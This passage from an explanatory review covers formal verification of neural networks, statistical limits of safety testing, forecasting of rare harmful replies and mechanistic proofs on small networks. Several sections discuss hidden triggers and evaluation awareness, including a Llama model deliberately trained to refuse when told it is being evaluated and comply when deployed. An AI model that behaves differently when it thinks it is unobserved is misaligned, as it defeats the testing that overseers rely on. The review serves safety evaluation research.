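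| Step | All *x* from 0 to 1 | *x* from 0 to 0.5 | *x* from 0.5 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* + *y* | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| relu(*x* + *y*) | 0 to 2 | 0 to 1.5 | 0.5 to 2 |
| *x* − *y* | −1 to 1 | −1 to 0.5 | −0.5 to 1 |
| relu(*x* − *y*) | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Output | −0.5 to 2.5 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2.5 |

For the whole region, the lowest possible output appears to be 0 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, so the proof fails, although the true minimum is 0.5. The −0.5 combines a sum of 0, which requires *x* = 0, with a difference of 1, which requires *x* = 1. Interval bounds treat the two units as independent, so the range they give may be too wide, but it always contains every possible output unless rounding errors break the guarantee. When the verifier splits the region in half and repeats the calculation, the calculated lower bound is 0 in both halves, which proves the claim for every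 input in the region.

Suppose somebody adds a hidden fault by subtracting 1,000 · relu(*x* − 0.999) from the output. This term is zero unless *x* is above 0.999, so random testing would find a negative output only about once in 16,000 attempts. The verifier would immediately compute that the term could lower the output by as much as 1, and its proof would fail. Further splitting would locate the corner where *x* = 1 and *y* = 0, where the output is −0.5.

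Splitting can require a lot of computation. If 300 of a network's units could each be on or off somewhere in the region, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Good verifiers avoid checking most of these by calculating tighter bounds, often by writing each unit's limits as formulas in the inputs instead of fixed numbers. Human understanding of the network can sometimes help too, as researchers found when they wrote proofs about a small transformer that picks the largest of four numbers.

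### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe the latest annual comparison of these tools. Eleven teams took part, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues. The organisers set 3,618 problems on 553 networks. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150. The problems mostly asked for a few kinds of property:

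- An image classifier's answer stays the same if each pixel changes by no more than a small amount.
- For a stated range of sensor readings, the predicted remaining life of an aircraft component stays within a stated range.
- A larger input never gives a smaller output, for example when a network estimates how many database records match a query.
- A network's output respects physical limits, such as the capacity of power lines, or keeps a drone stable.

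The networks ranged from about 100 parameters (weights and constants) to 138 million. The largest was VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. A problem's difficulty depends on how many inputs can vary as well as on the network's size. Some VGG-16 problems allowed only one pixel to change, and an image generator with up to 68 million parameters took only five numbers as input.

Transformers are harder to verify. The team behind α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, built a benchmark of image-reading transformers and deliberately kept them shallow and narrow, with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. These networks classified only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. Each problem was to determine whether a network's answer could change if every colour value in one image moved by up to 1/255 of its range. The competition also included a sentence classifier that took 30 numbers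 as input and had about 4,000 parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has about two million times as many parameters.

A successful proof in these image benchmarks covers only small changes to one picture. Even a hundred such proofs leave out almost all possible images, so they establish only a small part of the classifier's policy. But for a network with five inputs, a verifier may be able to cover every combination of values it could receive.

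One entrant, SobolBox, did not use the weights. It samples inputs, searches near the highest and lowest outputs it finds, and reports any violation. A violation found this way is conclusive, because anyone can confirm it by running the network on that input. When SobolBox finds none, it may report that the property holds, but its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound".

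### Stating what a language model should do

Larger and faster verifiers would still need a specification to check. The competition's specifications are formulas that constrain a network's numerical inputs and outputs. A new version of the standard format can also handle several networks in one specification, so it could express a numerical form of behavioural equivalence, such as the claim that two networks' outputs never differ by more than 0.01 in a given input region.

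Some claims about language models can be written as formulas for a verifier to check, such as the claim that a certain token never has a probability above 1% after any prompt in a given set. But people care more about whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, and no known formula defines exactly which replies would help. Banning particular words doesn't work, since the model could give the same instructions in other words or another language.

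The inputs are just as hard to specify. The image problems make sense because a small change to every pixel leaves a photograph looking the same. The nearest equivalent for text is a set of prompts with the same meaning, and such a set has no simple numerical boundary. A slightly shifted embedding may not correspond to any text, and changing a single word to "not" can reverse a request. A reply also takes hundreds of rounds, so a proof about whole replies has to cover every token the decoder might pick in each round.

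A second network could score how harmful a reply is, and the property to verify would be that the score stays low. The competition uses a similar setup for its image generator, which has to draw a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance. No formula gives the apparent distance of a drawn vehicle, so another trained network estimates it from the picture, and the verifier checks that the estimate is close to the requested distance. If the estimate is wrong, the proof can succeed even though the vehicle is in the wrong place.

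## What a finite set of tests can show

Nobody can try every prompt on a large language model, and there is no formula for harmful text that a verifier could check. Testers therefore run a sample of prompts and draw conclusions about the rest.

Suppose a company picks 10,000 prompts at random from those its users send, runs its chatbot once on each and finds no harmful reply. If the chatbot's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that 10,000 independent tests all pass is (1 − *p*)^10,000, or roughly e^(−10,000*p*). This falls to 5% when 10,000*p* is about 3, so a failure rate above 3/10,000, or 0.03%, would produce at least one harmful reply in more than 95% of such trials. Statisticians use the name "rule of three" for the general result that, after *n* tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

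At a billion uses a day, a rate of 0.03% would mean 300,000 failures daily. The tests can't rule out that many failures, though they don't show that there will be so many. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the company would need three billion tests without a failure, as many prompts as its users send in three days.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that test inputs and real inputs are drawn at random from the same population. If the company had written 100 prompts and reworded each a hundred times, the 10,000 results might be worth little more than 100 independent ones, for which the limit is 3%. If the company sampled from a population with no Thai prompts, the results put no limit on how often the chatbot fails in Thai.

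Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies only to the average failure rate. One chatbot might always fail on 0.03% of prompts, and another might fail 0.03% of the time on every prompt. Their policies are very different, but running each random prompt once can't distinguish them.

The same arithmetic applies to conventional software. In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software whose probability of failing in ten hours must be no more than 10⁻⁹, a typical requirement for systems such as aircraft controls. Software that just met this requirement would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for a failure to 114 years.

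Butler and Finelli also extrapolated from the bugs programmers had already fixed. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood also concludes that the reliability anyone can scientifically justify claiming is relatively modest.

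### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Recording only whether each test passed loses information. A chatbot that refuses a dangerous request may have had a one in a hundred chance of answering it, or one in a billion. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, call this chance the query's elicitation probability. They use these probabilities to predict failures in far more queries than they test.

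Their method comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maxima such as the worst flood in a century. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that one query in *n* reaches or exceeds. For large *n*, they expect

−log *Q*(*n*) = *C* · *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants, which they estimate from the ten riskiest test queries. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, for a tenfold increase in *n*. If it keeps shrinking at that rate, it will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then have about a 1.7% chance of getting a harmful reply, although nothing in the test set came close to that.

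Jones and colleagues tried this on several Claude models, with requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all their sample sizes, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest query were that close. About a third of all the forecasts for that query were too low, which is the more dangerous kind of error. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of a trend to the riskiest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

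Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes only a single pass through the network. Estimating the chance of any harmful reply requires sampling. In a smaller experiment that used sampling, 75% of the forecasts were correct about whether at least one query would get a harmful reply more than half the time.

Estimating how often a model gives harmful replies takes many samples when those replies are rare. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number needed with importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations, draw replies from that version, and weight each reply by its probability in the original model divided by its probability in the unsafe one. If a harmful reply has a probability of 0.0001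 in the original and 0.1 in the unsafe version, 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain it about 50 times. Each occurrence counts as 0.001 of a reply, so the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500 = 0.0001. The same number of samples from the original model would probably not contain the reply.

The method matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires the model's weights, so an evaluator with black-box access can't use it, but it doesn't require an explanation of how the model works.

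Angell and colleagues also show that testing a single reply per prompt can mislead. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without tricks to get around the models' safety training. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. For two of the five models, sampling more replies changed which one looked safer.

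Ordinary rewording can also change the risk of a harmful reply. The model Phi-4 had about a one in a million chance of replying harmfully to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but a 19% chance for the riskiest of 25 rewordings. A low estimate for one prompt is therefore poor evidence about another prompt with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues could still predict the worst risk in a large set of rewordings from a random 30% of them, because that set already contained the variation.

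Both groups assume that the tested queries come from the same distribution as later ones and that risk rises fairly smoothly towards the worst queries. A trigger can break the second assumption. If a chatbot has exactly the same output probabilities as a safe one except when the prompt contains a certain date, testing the riskiest queries without the date does not show what it does when the date appears.

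### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, calculates how much such a trigger can distort an estimate of risk. Let ε be the probability that a test input contains the trigger and δ the probability that an input in real use does. The two can differ unintentionally. One of his examples is a self-driving car whose tests include very little snow and whose owner lives where it snows constantly.

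Suppose a safe and an unsafe model behave identically except on inputs with the trigger, where the unsafe one does more harm. Let harm range from 0 to 1, and let *L* be the average extra harm on those inputs. If a fraction δ of inputs in real use contain the trigger, the unsafe model's average harm is higher by δ*L*.

If a tester draws *m* test inputs at random, the chance that none contains the trigger is (1 − ε)^*m*. In that case, her results fit both models equally well, so she has to give the same estimate for both. The true values are δ*L* apart, so her two errors must add up to at least δ*L*, which is an average of at least half that. Her expected error must therefore be at least (δ*L*/2)(1 − ε)^*m* for one of the models. Srivastava's published bound is half as large:

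(δ*L*/4)(1 − ε)^*m*

It is smaller because he counts only estimates on the wrong side of the midpoint between the two values, and treats each as an error of half the gap.

Suppose the trigger appears in one test input in 100,000, so that ε = 0.00001. After 10,000 random tests, there is a 90% chance that the tester has never seen it. If the trigger appears in a fifth of real inputs and always causes the greatest possible harm, δ is 0.2 and *L* is 1. Her expected error for one of the models is then at least 0.045, however she analyses the results. At a billion uses a day, that error is equivalent to 45 million harmful replies a day.

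She would need about 100,000 random tests on average to meet the trigger once. To meet it with a probability of at least 1 − η, it is enough to run

ln(1/η)/ε

tests, because the chance of missing it every time is at most e^(−*m*ε). That comes to about 300,000 tests for a 95% chance and 460,000 for 99%. Srivastava calls this number required, but his proof shows only that it is sufficient. The exact minimum for 95% is about two tests lower. Since ln(20) is about 3, the formula for 95% is the rule of three turned around. It assumes that the model misbehaves whenever the trigger is present and that the tester recognises the misbehaviour. If the model misbehaves on only a tenth of trigger inputs, she needs ten times as many tests.

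Testers don't have to draw inputs at random, though. They can follow up a strange reply, or try dates and phrases that seem suspicious. To cover this, Srivastava considers triggers with no pattern to find. Each possible input belongs to the trigger set with probability ε, and the tester's earlier results tell her nothing about the next input. Whatever she tries, it has a probability of ε of being a trigger input, so *m* attempts succeed with a probability of at most *m*ε. Her expected error for some model is at least

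(ε*L*/4)(1 − *m*ε)

This bound contains ε where the previous one contained δ. A set with no pattern makes up about the same share of real inputs as of test inputs, so its expected effect on real use is only ε*L*. The table compares the two bounds for the same example.

| Number of tests | Chance that random tests all miss the trigger | Error bound for random tests | Error bound when the tester chooses |
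|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90% | 0.045 | 0.00000225 |
| 50,000 | 61% | 0.030 | 0.00000125 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 0.018 | 0 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 0.0025 | 0 |

The bound for a tester who chooses her inputs starts out tiny. If she reported that the trigger did no harm, her error on the unsafe models would average only 0.00001. That could still mean 10,000 failures at a billion uses a day, but the theorem doesn't show that a careful tester would miss a trigger that is common in real use. She might find one quickly by trying inputs like the ones users send.

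Srivastava also shows, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that a model could misbehave on every real input while no efficient black-box tester could distinguish it from a safe one. This result requires whoever supplies the real inputs to have a secret the tester lacks. He notes that he constructed these models as worst cases and that his bounds don't imply that ordinary training produces them.

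Srivastava contrasts these limits with a result for white-box access, where the tester has a probe that reads the model's internals to detect whether the trigger is active. If the probe catches 90% of trigger inputs and correctly reports no trigger for 95% of the others, its quality γ is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. For an estimate of the risk to within 0.05 with 95% confidence, his formula, 18/(γ² × 0.05²) × ln(12/0.05), gives about 55,000 inputs from testing and as many from real use.

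This comparison gives the white-box tester two large advantages. She knows how accurate her probe is, which would be hard to measure without examples of the trigger. She also has inputs from real use, while the black-box tester had only random test inputs. A black-box tester with inputs from real use could run the model on them and average the harm. By Hoeffding's inequality, which Srivastava uses in his own proof, about 740 inputs would be enough for the same precision and confidence.

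The white-box calculation also uses the test sample to measure the harm on trigger inputs. With ε at 0.00001, 55,000 tests would contain about half a trigger input on average, so the tester would probably have to measure that harm on inputs from real use as well. In this comparison, access to real inputs helps more than access to the model's internals.

### When a model can recognise a test

A trigger can also be a sign that nobody is testing the model. For a statistician, evaluation awareness is then a case in which the testers' own procedure makes ε small and δ large. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models*, gives a theorem about this case. It has three assumptions:

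- The tester observes the model on a finite set of histories, which is only part of what the model could meet.
- The model's policy can depend on information that is correlated with being tested.
- At least two hypotheses about the model imply the same policy on every tested history and different policies elsewhere.

According to the theorem, no behavioural test confined to those histories can distinguish the two hypotheses. This is true, but it follows almost directly from the third assumption, because a test can't distinguish hypotheses that predict the same behaviour throughout it. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, because a model with no information about testing could also behave well on every tested input and badly on some others.

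The third assumption is easy to satisfy mathematically, since one can always change a function on inputs that nobody has tested. Whether training is likely to produce a model that satisfies it is an empirical question, which the theorem doesn't address. In the revised version, Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem illustrative and says he doesn't intend it as a universal impossibility result.

The theorem also doesn't apply to a complete input-output record, which has no untested histories on which two policies could differ.

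A more informative result in the same paper gives an upper bound on how differently a model can behave in testing and in use. The model can react to the difference only through what it observes, so its behaviour can't reveal more about whether it is being tested than its observations do. Santos-Grueiro measures how much the observations reveal using mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. If testing and use are equally likely beforehand, and the mutual information between the observations *Z* and the situation is *I* (in natural logarithms), the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in testing and in use is at most √(2*I*).

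Suppose tests differ from use only in a formatting habit that would let someone identify a test correctly 60% of the time. Then *I* is about 0.020 and the limit is about 0.20, so a model that never fails in testing could fail up to 20% of the time in use. If the habit let someone identify a test only 51% of the time, the limit would be 0.02. If nothing distinguished tests from use, the model would behave the same way in both on average, even if behaving differently would serve its goals.

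Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with simulated agents that cross a ten-by-ten grid with deadly lava on it. In the test layouts, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. In the layouts that represent real use, the guardrails are there only half the time. One agent avoids the lava in every layout. Another follows the safe path when it sees enough guardrails and takes a risky shortcut when it doesn't. He ran each agent 100,000 times in each setting:

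| | Failure rate in testing | Failure rate in use |
|---|---|---|
| Robust agent | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Agent that depends on guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The tests gave no reason to prefer the robust agent, and running more of the same kind would not have helped. But testing the other agent on five layouts drawn from real use would have revealed at least one failure about 96% of the time. Purely behavioural testing would therefore have been enough to find the problem, which these tests missed because they left out a common situation.

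It also doesn't require an agent that understands it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro describes a third agent that relies on guardrails to find its way and fails without them. A tester couldn't tell from the test layouts alone whether she had this kind of agent or one that switches to a different aim.

His other demonstration uses a real language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which he trained to output the label "REFUSE" when its instructions state that it is being evaluated and "COMPLY" when they state that it is deployed. With the standard wording of these instructions, the model gave the intended label every time, even for user prompts that were not in its training data. Anyone who tested it only with the standard evaluation wording would have found that it always output "REFUSE".

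He then reworded the instructions and ran 2,880 cases, in which the model gave the intended label only 15.9% of the time. This does not mean that it switched to the other policy in the remaining 84%. In two thirds of cases, it gave neither label:

| Meaning of the reworded instructions | "REFUSE" | "COMPLY" | Neither label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being evaluated | 458 | 0 | 982 |
| Deployed | 501 | 1 | 938 |

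Rewording the prompts is itself a behavioural test, and it partly exposed the model. A tester who knew only that the model always refused with the standard wording would have learned from the rewording that its behaviour depended heavily on the exact words, which would be a good reason not to trust the original result.

But the reworded prompts barely revealed the hidden policy. The model gave the label "COMPLY" once in 2,880 cases. After 1,440 reworded evaluation prompts with no "COMPLY", the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.2% on the rate of "COMPLY" for prompts of that kind, although the rate was 100% with the standard deployment wording. The breakdown under rewording might also be unrelated to the hidden policy, since a model trained to refuse in both situations could lose its labels in the same way. Testing such a model would show whether it does.

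A tester could also have found the hidden policy by telling the model that it was deployed, an obvious test. The demonstration is still a useful reply to people who think that training would rule out such models because they are needlessly complicated, since it shows that someone can deliberately produce one with ordinary fine-tuning. It can't show whether training also produces them unintentionally.

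### From tested inputs to untested ones

Test results imply nothing about untested inputs unless something else connects the two. Random sampling provides a connection that is easy to justify, but only for rates. If a company tests its chatbot on a random sample of real prompts, it can estimate an upper limit on how often the chatbot fails, but it won't learn what the chatbot will do on any particular prompt outside the sample.

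To predict individual replies, or to cover inputs from a different source, testers need an assumption about the model. In the turnstile example, this was an upper limit on the number of states, and Jones and colleagues assume that risk rises smoothly. People often rely on the less precise assumption that trained networks generally treat similar inputs similarly. Angell and colleagues found large effects from rewording, which shows that this assumption can fail for harmful replies. Past success gives it only limited support, since a model that handled one new kind of input well may not handle the next.

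A simple calculation shows how much the conclusion can depend on the background assumption. Suppose a tester thinks, before testing, that there is a 1% chance a model has a harmful trigger. The trigger would appear in one in 100,000 test inputs but one in five real inputs. The model would always misbehave when the trigger appeared and never misbehave without it.

By Bayes' rule, 10,000 test inputs without a failure reduce the tester's probability that the model is unsafe from 1% to 0.91%, so nearly all her confidence in the model came from before the test. Someone who began at 50% would still be at 47.5%, so two people can see the same clean results and reasonably disagree about whether the model is safe. After 300,000 tests without a failure, the tester who started at 1% would be at about 0.05%. Thirty prompts drawn from real use, also without a failure, would reduce the same 1% to about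 one in 80,000.

Making tests resemble real use can therefore help more than running many extra tests. In Srivastava's analysis, if the total variation distance between the test inputs and the inputs in real use is τ, the tester's estimate of average harm is off by at most τ*L*, plus the usual sampling error. A trigger with probability ε in testing and δ in use requires a distance of at least δ − ε, so bringing the two distributions closer limits how much more common the trigger can be in use.

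When failures are rare, the test prompts have to match real ones extremely closely. With a distance of 0.001 between them, the tests could still miss failures in one use out of a thousand, or a million a day for a service used a billion times a day. Measuring such a small distance between two collections of text would be difficult. A tester could train a program to distinguish test prompts from real ones, but if the program failed, a more capable model might still detect a difference it had missed.

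Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or running a small beta test. A random sample of last month's conversations contains the spelling mistakes, odd requests and languages of real users. It also contains fewer signs of a test, which some current models appear to detect. But it can't include requests that users haven't thought of yet. People who want to misuse a model also change their prompts after seeing how it responds, so their attempts don't come from a fixed distribution.

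Testing can continue after release, using inputs from real use. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability seen so far and using it to forecast how much longer a deployment can continue at low risk. If the trend steepened, a company could step in before the first serious failure. If the failure had a sharp trigger, however, the company might have no warning before it happened.

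## Testing and mechanistic analysis compared on small networks

Testers who understood how a network computes its outputs might not have to assume that it treats untested inputs like tested ones. The value of this understanding is hard to measure on a large language model, because nobody has the right answers to compare with. On a small network, researchers can run every input, or billions of them, and then check how close a mechanistic method comes to the right answers and how much computation it saves.

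In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned explanations of small transformers into proofs of the models' accuracy. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that funded this work, has since developed ways to estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running it.

### Finding the largest of four numbers

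Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers, each from a different random starting point, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one attention head, no ReLU units and about 8,300 weights. There are 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, which is few enough to test them all. On average, the networks got 99.92% of inputs right.

The researchers worked out the algorithm by examining one network, then confirmed that the others had the same features. It has two steps:

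1. At the last position, the head attends more to larger numbers. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of the attention by about 3.4. The order of the numbers hardly matters.
2. The head copies what it attends to, raising the score of each number roughly in proportion to the attention on it.

For the input 5, 38, 41, 20, the number 41 gets about 41 times as much attention as 38, because it is 3 larger and 3.44³ ≈ 41. It receives nearly 98% of the total attention, so its score rises most. For the input 40, 40, 41, 40, the right answer, 41, gets only 53% of the attention, because it gets 3.44 times as much as each 40 and there are three 40s.

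Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7. This rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only one input in 7,000.

### Shorter proofs and lower guarantees

An explanation like this can be right in outline without showing how often the network makes mistakes. Gross and colleagues therefore used it to write proofs of a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof combines a calculation on the network's weights with a general argument that the result can never exceed the network's true accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They tried 102 strategies on all 151 networks, and the table gives averages for four of the strategies.

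| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic with the most simplifications | 2²¹ | 28.3% | 2¹³ |

Running the network as a black box on every possible input gives a complete input-output record and the exact accuracy, but the compute required grows at least 64-fold with each extra number in the input.

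The cubic proof uses some knowledge of how the network is built. In a network with a single attention head, the output scores are a weighted average of the effects of the numbers it attends to, plus a small direct contribution from the last number. Because of this averaging, correct answers on some simple inputs guarantee correct answers on more complicated ones. For the input 50, 7, 31, 20, the simple inputs are those that contain the largest number, the last number and at most one of the others, such as 50, 7, 7, 20 and 50, 31, 31, 20. If the network answers 50 to all of these, it must also answer 50 to the original.

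The number of cases in the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, however many numbers the input contains. Adding a fifth number to the input would increase the computation the proof requires by only about 60%, according to the group's formula.

The guaranteed accuracy is lower than the true accuracy because the proof counts an input as wrong whenever it can't show that the network's answer is right. If the network fails on one simple input, the proof also counts every input that depends on it as wrong, although the network may get most of those right.

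The cubic proof establishes the network's top answer for every input it covers, even though nobody has run most of them. If the decoder always picks the top answer, the proof also establishes the policy on those inputs. Random testing can't establish the answer for inputs that haven't been run. However, a tester who ran 10,000 random inputs could estimate the average accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence, using about 1/1,700 of the computation needed to run every input. If she needs only that average and can accept a small chance of error, random testing is hard to beat on this task.

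Sub-cubic proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they have to rely on the explanation of how the network works. One shortcut uses the fact that larger numbers get more attention whatever the last number is. The proof can then treat all numbers well below the largest as a group and assume the worst case for them. Another shortcut replaces the table of attention between all pairs of numbers with its main pattern, which is about 620 times as strong as the next one.

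Knowing which quantities matter can also make a proof tighter without making it longer. Much of the work is finding the smallest possible sum of two contributions. In a made-up example, the first contribution is 0 if the largest number is 50 and 10 if it is 51. The second is between 10 and 11 for 50, and between 0 and 1 for 51. The smallest possible sum is 10, but a proof that minimises the two contributions separately gets 0, because it assumes that the largest number is 50 for the first contribution and 51 for the second. Interval bounds in formal verification are loose for the same reason.

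A researcher who knows that the second contribution depends mainly on the largest number can move its average, 10.5 or 0.5, into the first. The first contribution is then 10.5 in both cases and the rest of the second is at least −0.5, so the minimum sum is again 10. This trick raised the guarantee of the sub-cubic proof from 34.9% to 70.2% with about the same amount of computation.

Understanding the network greatly reduced the computation needed in this experiment, but further reductions weakened the result much more. The cubic proof takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input and loses 4.6 percentage points. The sub-cubic proof takes only 16 times fewer operations than the cubic proof and loses another 25 points.

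### Unexplained dimensions and compounding errors

The last column of the table shows the group's measure of how much a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully, assuming that the proof is right about the network's structure. Without any knowledge of the structure, one needs 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. Knowing how the parts fit together reduces this to the 12,800 entries (roughly 2¹⁴) in the tables that describe the parts, three of which are 64 by 64 and two of which are small.

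Shorter proofs generally left fewer dimensions unexplained, and Gross and colleagues conclude that short proofs both require and provide understanding. But a low count doesn't show that an explanation is correct, because a simple but wrong explanation would also leave few dimensions unexplained. The accuracy that a proof guarantees helps check whether the explanation fits the network. Among proofs of the same length, the guaranteed accuracy tended to be higher for networks whose attention was closer to the single pattern that the explanation assumes.

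The shortest proofs give weak guarantees largely because of small errors that the explanation doesn't cover. Suppose that every number in a calculation has an error of up to 0.01, and each step adds up 100 such numbers. If all the errors have the same sign, the total error after one step can reach 1. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.1. After three steps, the worst case is 10,000 and the typical error is about 10.

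A proof has to allow for the worst case unless someone can show that it doesn't occur. Three matrices (tables of weights) determine the attention in these networks. When the group replaced each matrix with its main pattern, the worst-case error for the combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless. Multiplying the matrices together first would have prevented this, but the group was trying to avoid that computation.

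They suspect that networks often have no short, understandable reason why such errors cancel. These networks have only one layer, and if the suspicion is right, the problem would get worse with more layers, since each adds another step.

### Proofs for other small networks

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), one of two follow-ups that apply the approach to different tasks, studies networks that do clock arithmetic. Earlier researchers had described what the ReLU layer of such networks computes, but not how. The paper explains the layer as numerical integration (estimating the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces) and supports this with a formal proof.

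*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studies networks that combine two operations, such as rotations, into one. Two earlier papers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their internal structure. A fuller explanation made it possible to prove useful guarantees for a large fraction of the networks. Many of the networks for which the proofs failed turned out not to fit the explanation, so attempting the proofs exposed gaps that a plausible description could have hidden.

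Progress beyond such tasks has been slow. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that researchers at the Alignment Research Center believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They failed to understand one with 432 despite substantial effort. The networks that find the largest of four numbers have many more parameters, so size is not the only difficulty. Hilton's standard for understanding a network also requires more than a correct outline of its algorithm.

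### Estimating an average from the weights

Gross and colleagues suggest that future work could replace worst-case guarantees with estimates that assume unexplained errors behave typically. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to finding the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) over random inputs. An MLP is made only of layers of units such as ReLUs, with no attention heads.

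The behavioural method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. Wu and colleagues instead start from a description of how the inputs are distributed and calculate from the weights how that distribution changes at each layer, without running the network on any input.

Their description uses cumulants, a series of statistics that summarise a distribution. First-order cumulants are averages. Second-order cumulants are variances, which measure how much each activation varies, and covariances, which measure how much two activations vary together. Cumulants of third and higher order are zero for a bell curve and measure how far the distribution departs from one.

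A single ReLU unit shows how the calculation works. Suppose that it has weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and that its two inputs follow independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. Its total before the ReLU also follows a bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. For such a total, the average output of a ReLU is

σ/√(2π)

where σ is the square root of the variance. With σ = 1, the average is 0.399. Someone who estimated it by sampling would need about 21,000 random inputs to get a typical error of 1%.

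The average output is harder to calculate in the next layer. The variance of the first unit's output is 0.341. A second unit, with weights of 0.8 and −0.6, has an output with the same average and variance, independent of the first. If a unit in the next layer subtracts the second output from the first, its total has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 = 0.682. The formula would give an average output of 0.329 if this total followed a bell curve, but the true average is 0.282.

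The error arises because the total doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, it is exactly zero a quarter of the time, when both first-layer units are off. Adding a correction for the fourth-order cumulant improves the estimate to 0.313. In a wide network, each total combines hundreds of activations instead of two. This usually brings it much closer to a bell curve, so a few cumulants can be enough.

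### Results on random networks

For a network with *n* units per layer, one run takes about *n*² multiplications per layer. Sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to bring the typical error down to ε. The two methods therefore have these costs, ignoring constant factors:

Sampling: *n*²/ε²

Best version of cumulant propagation: *n*/ε²

With 256 units per layer and an error of 0.001, the formulas give about 66 billion for sampling and 260 million for the cumulant method. The cumulant method needs less computation because it stores the higher cumulants compactly. The third-order ones alone would otherwise take 256³ numbers, about 16.8 million. Without compact storage, the method needs as much computation as sampling. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error, and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLUs.

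The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports experiments on ReLU networks with 256 units per layer and four hidden layers (the layers between input and output). The best versions of its mechanistic method beat sampling at computing budgets that spanned seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the operations. They often took longer to run than sampling, which the paper attributes to code that nobody had seriously optimised for the hardware.

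Wu's group also tested rare events by changing the last step to output 1 if a total exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise. The average output is then the probability of exceeding 3. A tester could run 5,695 random inputs with about as much computation as cumulant propagation uses. If the true probability is well below 1 in 5,695, she will usually see no such event, and her estimate is worse on average than guessing zero. Cumulant propagation's typical error was under 30% for events a hundred times rarer than that, or about 1 in 570,000. It remained better than the alternatives until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer.

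A method that could do this for a chatbot would be very useful, because it could estimate the rate of failures that no test had produced. But the networks in these experiments were untrained and had random weights. The theorem also guarantees a small error only on average over random weights, not for any particular network. Someone who chose the weights could hide a trigger in cumulants that the method leaves out.

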